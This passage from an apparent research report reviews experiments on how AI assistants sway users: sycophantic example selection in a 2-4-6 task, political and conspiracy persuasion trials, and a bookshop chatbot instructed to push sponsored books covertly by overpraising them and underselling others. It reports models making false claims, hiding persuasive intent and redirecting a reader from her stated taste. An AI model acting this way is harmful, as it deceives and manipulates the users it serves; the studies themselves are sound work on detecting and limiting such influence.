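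The first bracket is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. Its denominator is the probability the user would have given to seeing d₁. The second bracket is how often a sycophantic agent produces d₁. The denominator and the second bracket are the same sum, so they cancel. This leaves p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀), summed over all possible examples. The probabilities of the examples add up to 1, so the result is p(h|d₀), the belief she started with. With an unbiased agent, the second bracket would be the true frequency of d₁, so nothing would cancel and the evidence could move her towards the truth.

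Individual users can become more certain even when the average belief across users does not change. Someone who keeps receiving examples drawn from her own hypothesis grows increasingly certain of it. This can happen even if she has no wish to be right, does not ignore bad news, and every review she reads is real. Her only mistake is to assume that the assistant chose the reviews without regard to what she said. A user who knew how it chose them could discount them, so the argument is strongest for people who do not suspect it.

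### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to guess it and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then supplied another sequence that obeyed the rule, and participants guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Depending on the group, a participant who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

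| Sequences the chatbot supplied | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| The chatbot's own choice, without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions found the rule least often and still became more confident. Their results were statistically equivalent, within the margins Batista and Griffiths set, to those of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is no worse than the rate for the chatbot without special instructions, so the choice of sequences probably did more harm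 than praise would.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Sequences that fitted the guess did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than sequences that contradicted it, and the default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one by only a narrow margin. The large difference between the default and random groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, against 2% of the group that saw only confirming sequences, so the fall of 57 points is less certain.

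Random sequences also led to about twice as many discoveries as deliberate contradiction. When an agent always argues with the user, her guess still determines what she sees, whereas the random sequences did not depend on her guess.

Hotel preferences have no hidden rule, but the argument about growing confidence still applies. The traveller's hypothesis may be that she is the kind of person who likes the centre. If the assistant replies with charming central hotels and good reasons to stay in them, each example fits her hypothesis and she becomes surer of it. Batista and Griffiths accept that matching what the user already thinks is often correct in creative work. It is also correct for someone who knows she wants the centre and has asked for a list. But it misleads people who are still finding out what they want, and the assistant may be unable to tell the two kinds of user apart because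 both say the same thing.

### Warmth, style and personal details

Two experiments from 2026 give mixed support to the idea that users are more likely to adopt an agent's views when it is friendly, talks the way they do or refers to their lives.

Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended a budget to cover the risks. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. Everyone received the same arguments, but a warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, and a personal version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

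The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and personal references, each used alone, made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale. An assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Decisions did not differ detectably between versions. In every version, 54% to 60% of people who had approved the budget now rejected it, while fewer than 10% of those who had rejected it now approved it. Neither warmth nor personal references measurably changed trust.

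Personal references also made the answers about 21 words longer. Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations inspire more confidence, but the extra length did not help here. Yazan and colleagues suggest that analogies to someone's hobby may dilute an argument because they contain nothing about the budget. The researchers could not separate the effect of personal references from those of length and readability.

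Personal details were more effective in another study. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the data supported several sensible rankings. An assistant, also based on GPT-5.4, then argued for a ranking that the experimenters had assigned it in advance. For some participants, it matched its tone to their personality. For others, it connected its arguments to their age, income, household and values, telling one kind of person, for example, that they would rather own something that lasts.

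When the assistant used personal arguments, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not, and participants moved further towards the assistant's ranking. Matching the participant's style had no reliable effect. Participants who heard personal arguments said they were influenced more, but they did not rate the assistant as detectably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so a developer who monitored only those ratings would have seen almost no sign of the effect.

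Two things may explain why personal details helped in one experiment and not in the other. A person's age and tolerance for risk affect which shares suit them, while an interest in gardening has no bearing on a flood budget. The investors also had their own ranking to reconsider, whereas the city and its barrier were new to everyone. Neither study tested these explanations.

In the stock experiment, participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. Personal arguments changed the rankings but had no detectable effect on these ratings. An agent that stored the rankings would therefore record a changed preference, while one that stored the ratings might record hardly any change. Slovic's gamblers likewise gave different answers when choosing between bets than when pricing them.

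### A weak leaning, stored as a firm preference

Suppose the traveller leans only slightly towards the centre, and before the conversation would have said she was 55% sure she preferred a central hotel. After an assertive recommendation and a few well-chosen examples, she would say 85%. The assistant would record "prefers central hotels" in either case. Asking her afterwards how sure she is would not solve the problem, because she would honestly answer 85% and the assistant would store that figure.

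Training labels can exaggerate a leaning in the same way. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A and its confident tone persuades another 30 to choose it, the fitted difference in scores rises from about 0.4 to 2.2.

None of these five experiments measures this step directly, because no agent in them saved a participant's answer as a preference and used it later. Rahman and colleagues come closest, because they recorded preferences before and after the conversation on a question without a right answer. Across all groups, 47% of participants changed their ranking, so an agent that saved the second ranking would have stored a different order for nearly half of them. Average confidence in the ranking also rose, from 73 to about 80. However, everyone had a conversation, so some of these changes may have come from thinking about the companies for longer.

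A direct test would compare what people say they want before the agent says anything with the note the agent writes after the conversation. It would also need a group that never talks to the agent. Asking the same users again soon afterward, with the agent switched off, would not be enough, because in the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had received no feedback were still closer to the AI's level of confidence after it was gone.

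## Persuasion on political and factual beliefs

Large trials of political persuasion already include two parts of such a test, a record of each person's opinion before the conversation and a comparison group that hears no argument. They deal with policies and factual claims instead of hotels, and no agent stores the result for later use. But with thousands of participants, they can measure a conversation's influence more precisely than most of the experiments described so far.

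*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

### Measuring a change of mind

Participants rated their agreement with statements about one policy on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to a model that had instructions to win them over to a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is

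effect = average second rating after persuasion − average second rating in the control group

Suppose one group moves from 48 to 60 after talking to the AI, and the control group moves from 48 to 51 just from answering twice. The AI's effect is then 9 points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give 12.

The average effect was 9.4 points on the rating scale, or 15.2 among people who disagreed with the position at the start. These points do not represent the percentage of people who changed sides. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the only model in that follow-up.

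Other trials have found both similar and smaller effects. In experiments before national elections, chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris and opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the style of a chatbot's messages but not their arguments, in which attitudes moved by only 2.5 to 4 points. Even effects of this size can matter, because most political campaigning achieves little. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

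### What made some models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to see what made the difference.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| The developer's later training | Two versions of GPT-4o, seven months apart | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion | Open-source models, with and without a reward model | 2.3 |
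| Training for persuasion | Commercial models, with and without a reward model | 0.6 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" (paraphrased) | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. By these estimates, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points, less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. That gap came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when its developer teaches it how to respond to people.

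To train models for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model from 56,283 earlier conversations. It scored each possible reply by how much the reply was likely to change the participant's opinion, instead of by raters' preferences. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A simpler method, which trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, had no significant effect on persuasion.

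Personalisation added less than a point with every method Hackenburg and colleagues used. The most elaborate methods used the participant's stated opinion, the reasons for it and nine further details, including age, education and party. Personal arguments had a much larger effect in the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

The best single predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims that a reader could in principle check. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Techniques that psychologists had recommended, such as appealing to the participant's moral values or first drawing out their views at length (deep canvassing), persuaded fewer people than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

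Many of these claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of them, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

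The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones. A shopping or travel assistant instructed to sell could also make false claims without being told to lie.

### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

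*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with groups of increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a policy before and after a text conversation, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In most groups, the best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

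| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
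| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages and made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to be statistically reliable.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which may have held them back. The contest also provides little evidence about spoken conversation or persuasion between friends who already trust each other.

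A separate experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Its 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by 21 pence. The money was real, but it was a small sum participants had only just received.

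In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who rated their policies again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the charity experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

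Because of this decay, an agent's records can become outdated. A record made straight after the conversation would include the full 12.9-point change and would stay the same while most of the change in the person wore off. Months later, the agent could still be acting on an opinion that its user held only briefly.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Persuasion by AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims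 as true and none as false.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted better than the effects on policy opinions, possibly because participants received answers to their own evidence, which few people in their lives may have been able to give them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later extended the method to antisemitic theories and also found a reduction in belief (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

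*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a hopeful reading of the first study, that people had changed their minds because the evidence was good. The 3,996 American participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage on average. Jones and colleagues likewise found that truth helped little when participants were unsure.

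Some safeguards worked. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, and simply telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote them. Arguments against the theories also produced very large changes in belief more often than arguments for them did. But participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who had heard the case against. So users who trust an agent more after a conversation may have been misled by it.

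### From paid conversations to everyday use

Everyday assistants rarely have instructions to change someone's mind about policy, and nobody pays users to listen. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much these conditions matter by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

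Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The open conversation came at the end of the trial, so its effect had less time to fade, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

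Political campaigns have the same difficulty getting people's attention. Some used AI agents to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. One firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million messages and had about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes such figures as evidence that the laboratory results do not carry over to real life. He adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still underperformed the polls. That result is weak evidence, because many things affect elections and most of the money he mentions went on advertisements, which cannot hold a conversation. The low response rates support his view more strongly.

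A traveller who asks her assistant to recommend a hotel is already paying attention and will probably read the answer. Kalla's result is therefore less reassuring about assistants that people consult for advice than about chatbots that insert politics into conversations about other subjects. The effect of repeated open advice is also unclear, because the large trials mostly measured a single conversation on each issue.

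According to CBS News, the campaign agents record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use this information to shape later messages. If an agent convinces a voter that crime is her town's main problem and then records crime as her chief concern, the campaign may mistake its own message for local opinion. Neither report gives evidence of how often this happens.

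Participants who report their own opinions may also be telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. This is less likely to be the full explanation when effects last for months or extend to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, these participants were also paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort.

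### Trust in the speaker and the strength of the case

Several results suggest that people respond more to what a message contains than to who wrote it. The AI beat expert humans even though participants did not know which they were talking to, and it used fewer emphatic words than they did, so a more confident tone cannot explain its lead. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by AI in an experiment. Support moved by nearly 10 points whether the arguments were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the conspiracy dialogues worked even for people who strongly distrusted AI.

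But trust also depends on whether readers think the writer is on their side, and an AI label tells them little about that. Information about motive does seem to matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot had less influence on participants who first saw a card disclosing its aim of persuading them and its exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning also reduced AI's influence. In ordinary studies, participants may assume that an AI provided by scientists is neutral, as PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* points out. Users of a commercial assistant may assume the same with less reason.

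Content and trust are also hard to separate because a factual claim persuades only someone who believes it. In the contest with expert humans, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check most of them, so she may take nearly all of them on trust even if she has no particular faith in AI.

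### Changing what someone believes and what she wants

An agent can change a person's choice by changing her beliefs about the options or by changing what she wants from them. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon values the quiet of the river hotel at 5 points. Against this, she weighs the risk of being stuck in town late at night. Let p be the chance that the trams will have stopped running and w the number of points she would lose if they had. She chooses the central hotel if

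p × w > 5

At first she thinks she has a 20% chance of being stuck, which would make the trip 10 points worse for her. The product is 2, so she prefers the river. The assistant might tell her that the trams usually stop early, which raises her estimate to 80% and the product to 8. Or it might convince her that late evenings are the best part of a city break, so that being stuck would make the trip 40 points worse. With the chance still at 20%, the product is again 8. She books the central hotel in both cases, and the assistant stores "prefers central hotels".

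If the chance of being stuck in Vienna is 20% on her next trip, the traveller whose belief changed will again want a quiet hotel by the river, while the one whose wishes changed will want the centre. If the claim about the trams turned out to be false, a correction would undo the change in belief, much as corrections undid belief in conspiracies, but it would not undo the change in wishes.

The results of political persuasion trials are ambiguous in the same way, because people's agreement with a policy depends on both what they expect it to do and what they care about. Factual claims changed agreement ratings the most in these trials, so much of the change was probably in beliefs, but the ratings alone cannot confirm this.

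Actions can be just as ambiguous. In the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who already did. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best at raising support but, in the second experiment, the worst at producing signatures. An agent that treated every new signature as a changed opinion would often be wrong, because many of the signers had supported the cause before the conversation.

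An agent could tell such cases apart only if it stored the reason along with the choice. A note like "chose the centre because she thought the trams stopped early" would at least let the agent check Vienna's tram timetable before leaving out the hotels by the river.

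## A shopping assistant that favours sponsored books

Online bookshops usually record what a customer bought but not why, and recommend more of the same, so they treat her purchases as her preferences. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much a shopping assistant that promotes sponsored books can influence what people choose, and whether people still want what they chose after learning about the promotion.

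### Choosing a free book

Salvi and colleagues preregistered two experiments. They ran the first in January 2026 with three versions of the shop, and the second in February with two more. The 2,012 participants were American adults who read e-books at least one day a week. Each picked one book to receive after the study from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40.

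In the chat versions, a language model took the participant's request, searched the catalogue and displayed the five closest matches. The software marked one of the five at random as sponsored. Nobody had paid for the book's promotion, and on average it suited the participant no better than the other four. People who ignored the promotion would therefore choose the sponsored book about 20% of the time, and any clear excess must come from the promotion. Each participant talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

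The five versions promoted the sponsored books in different ways:

- **Search with placement.** An ordinary search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat with placement.** The sponsored book came first of the five, and every book appeared with its catalogue description.
- **Chat with persuasion.** The model wrote its own descriptions. It had instructions to push participants strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
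- **Chat with persuasion and labels.** The model had to persuade just as strongly, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Chat with hidden persuasion.** The model had to persuade without arousing suspicion, for instance by keeping all its descriptions to a similar length.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
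|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

### Position and description

Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The rate in the search version was close enough to 20% that chance could explain the difference. Chat with placement did better than chance but not reliably better than search, so the conversational format added little by itself. Instructing the model to persuade raised the rate from 26.8% to 61.2%. The sponsored book came first in both of these versions, so its position can't explain the gap. The versions differed in what the model wrote about the five books.

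The description of the books mattered far more in this experiment than their order. That may not hold everywhere, because these participants could easily look at all five books, whereas the traveller to Lisbon heard about only one of the forty hotels that fitted her request. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of framing from that of persuasion, because the models gave reasons and made some unsupported claims as well as choosing what to emphasise.

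All five models could do this. Under open persuasion, the rate ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, none of the differences was statistically reliable.

### Selling one book by underselling four

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven techniques, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less so. Three language models labelled 1,207 conversations from the persuasion versions for these techniques. A technique counted as present only if all three models detected it, and their labels matched those of human coders well on a sample.

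Under open persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The models connected sponsored books to the participant's own tastes 65 points more often, and credited them with acclaim that was unverifiable from the catalogue 43 points more often. Provably false praise was rare, with a gap of 3 points. Unsponsored books were 55 points more likely to come with a caveat or warning, and 42 points more likely to get a flat, minimal description. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

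Superlatives were too common to explain why some conversations succeeded and others failed. The two best predictors of success were techniques aimed at the other four books. Participants were 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model warned against all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated them equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the unsponsored books and 12 for appeals to the participant's tastes. These correlations may not be causal, because the models chose their techniques during the conversation and may have adapted them to people who already seemed persuadable.

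In the political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims. A flat description gives the reader nothing to check. If the model only calls a book a collection of horror stories, the statement is true, but the reader can't tell that the model would have written three enthusiastic sentences if the book had been sponsored.

Underselling can also distort the preference record beyond the purchase itself. When a buyer chooses one book from five, the choice looks like four comparisons in which she preferred the chosen book. A system that learns from such comparisons would estimate that she likes the other four less, when she may only have read dull descriptions of them.

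### Labels, warnings and detection

After shopping, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The average score was 17.9% under open persuasion and 9.5% when the persuasive intent was hidden.

Most people with a score of zero had not noticed any bias. Under open persuasion, 22% reported some, and they named the right books 80% of the time. Under hidden persuasion, 15% reported bias, which was not significantly different from the 11% to 12% in the two versions that relied on placement. Hiding the intent made the models less persuasive, because they gave up some of their most effective techniques. Flat descriptions of the other books almost disappeared, and appeals to personal taste were about half as lopsided.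 Even so, hidden persuasion beat chat with placement by 14 points.

With labels and a warning, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than under persuasion without labels. This difference could be due to chance, as the labels may have cut the rate by as much as 15 points or increased it slightly. The two versions were also tested in separate experiments, a few weeks apart.

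More surprisingly, 60% of the people who had read the warning and seen the labels said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants took the label as a fact about the product and did not connect it with what the chatbot was telling them. Some may also have thought that a promotion announced in advance does not count as bias, in which case the score understates how much they noticed. The disclosure cards that reduced a political chatbot's influence were more detailed than a "Sponsored" label, which does not show shoppers that the model is disparaging the alternatives.

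### The book or a dollar

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Salvi and colleagues had offered two dollars in a pilot, and almost everyone took the money. Even at one dollar, about two-thirds gave up a book that cost around seven dollars. In the same session, participants had rated their likelihood of reading the book within a month at more than 4 out of 5 on average. As with Slovic's gamblers, how much participants seemed to value their choice depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

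People who had been through a sales pitch kept their books about as often as everyone else. The rates ranged from 30% to 39%, with no reliable differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people, since those who had only gone along with the chatbot should have been quick to take the money instead.

Next, participants learned the purpose of the study and which books had been sponsored, and they could change their decision. Under open persuasion, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while the other 126, about five in six, still kept the book. Not all of the 152 had chosen a sponsored book, so disclosure may have mattered more to those who had. But even if all 26 who switched had sponsored books, roughly 70% of the keepers with sponsored books would have stayed with their choice, assuming that people with sponsored books had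 initially kept them as often as the rest of the group. The share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, including the one with labels, and by only 1 point in the search version.

Disclosure therefore left most of the kept choices in place, but this says nothing about where the choices came from. The experiment makes it possible to estimate how many sponsored choices were agent-shaped feedback. Using chat with placement as the comparison, the smallest possible share is

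agent-shaped share = (rate with persuasion − rate with placement) / rate with persuasion

This share is 56% for open persuasion, or (61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2, compared with 52% with labels and 34% with hidden persuasion. So if the shop stored every sponsored choice from the open persuasion group as a preference, more than half of those entries would reflect the model's instructions, and the shop could not tell which ones.

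Asking buyers to confirm their choices would not show which choices the agent had shaped either. That would work only if buyers endorsed those choices less often than other choices. In the experiment, the persuaded group was, if anything, slightly more likely to keep their books, with 38% doing so compared with 30% of the group that saw placement only. After full disclosure, the figures were 32% and 27%. Satisfaction ratings would also have missed the persuasion, since both groups rated their experience with the assistant at 4.16 out of 5.

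A defender of the assistant could reply that nobody seems to have lost anything. All five books were among the closest matches to the participant's request, she valued the one she got as much as other people valued theirs, and she had less trouble deciding. On this view, the assistant is like a good bookseller who urges a favourite novel on an undecided customer. If all that matters is whether buyers are content, the experiment offers little evidence of harm.

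But the participants valued the book minutes after reading the model's praise and before reading the book itself, so the praise could have influenced their valuation too. The study also chose the sponsored books at random, which removed the conflict of interest that worries critics. A real shop would promote whatever earned it the most, which could be an expensive or mediocre book. Participants also paid nothing, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to costlier purchases or repeated use. Even a buyer who is happy with a political thriller that the assistant talked her into could be worse off later if the shop takes that choice as a guide to her taste and recommends more thrillers that she doesn't want.

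### Two novels by the same author

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had run a simpler version in January 2024, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024). They asked 528 people in the United Kingdom to make a hypothetical choice between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, after up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. They instructed the assistant to favour one novel subtly, without lying, and varied the novel by participant group.

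Participants were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a novel when the assistant favoured that novel than when the assistant favoured the other one. Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of consumers switching. No group had a neutral assistant, but if the steering worked equally well in both directions, it moved choices by about 18 points compared with a neutral assistant.

Despite the title, 61% of participants noticed the steering, and nearly all of them could say which novel the assistant favoured. A much larger share noticed than in the later experiments, probably because the instructions had told participants that the bot acted for a seller who preferred to sell certain books. They could also earn a bonus for answering the questions about steering correctly. The assistant still influenced people who noticed. It may have influenced the others more, but the evidence for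 that is weak.

In one published conversation, a reader says she likes fantasy and crime novels, which points towards *Kafka on the Shore*, a book with talking cats. The assistant, which has to sell the realistic novel *Norwegian Wood*, agrees but says it is always exciting to try something outside one's usual genres. She replies that she is open to new things and often tries them. The assistant then cites her adventurous spirit, and later her willingness to explore new genres, as reasons to choose *Norwegian Wood*. Her answer may well be true, but the assistant prompted it and then used it in place of the preference she had volunteered.

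### Advertising in assistants today

Assistants already face commercial pressure. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Only people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

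OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it says it optimises for what is most helpful to the user. It also says that ads are always clearly labelled and kept separate from the answers, and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, OpenAI's head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, said that some business partners had asked for things the company would not do. Anthropic, a competitor, mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials, one of which showed a therapist interrupting a session to advertise a dating site.

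If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's ads will resemble the placement versions of the book experiment more than the persuasion versions. The placement versions hardly changed what people chose, so the promise addresses the greater danger, which is commercial influence on what the model writes about the options.

Two features make the boundary less clear. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a separate system built on a language model that interprets the conversation, selects the ad and writes a short introduction linking it to the chat. Osmundson points out that this description comes from OpenAI and is not independent evidence. In the book experiment, connecting a product to what the user had said was the only promotional technique that reliably predicted success. The second feature is agents sponsored by businesses, which OpenAI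 has been testing since September. Such an agent would presumably speak for the advertiser. The closest test so far is the version of the book experiment with persuasion and labels, in which more than half of participants chose a sponsored book.

OpenAI's promise applies only to OpenAI. A bookshop or hotel chain that runs its own assistant decides what the assistant should favour, and a company can plant entries in an assistant's memory without buying advertising.

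An advertiser's records show that an ad came first, but an ordinary recommendation can influence a user without leaving a trace in other companies' records. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, studied people who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it, that person searched for it on Google within a week 7.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. For brands of the same kind that the assistant had not named, the rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

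Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells this kind of analysis, and they do not disclose how many people they studied. They also did not assign the recommendations at random, so some users may already have had the brand in mind when they started the conversation. But if the effect is real, a search engine will record what looks like spontaneous interest in, say, Garmin watches, even though an assistant suggested them.

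### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

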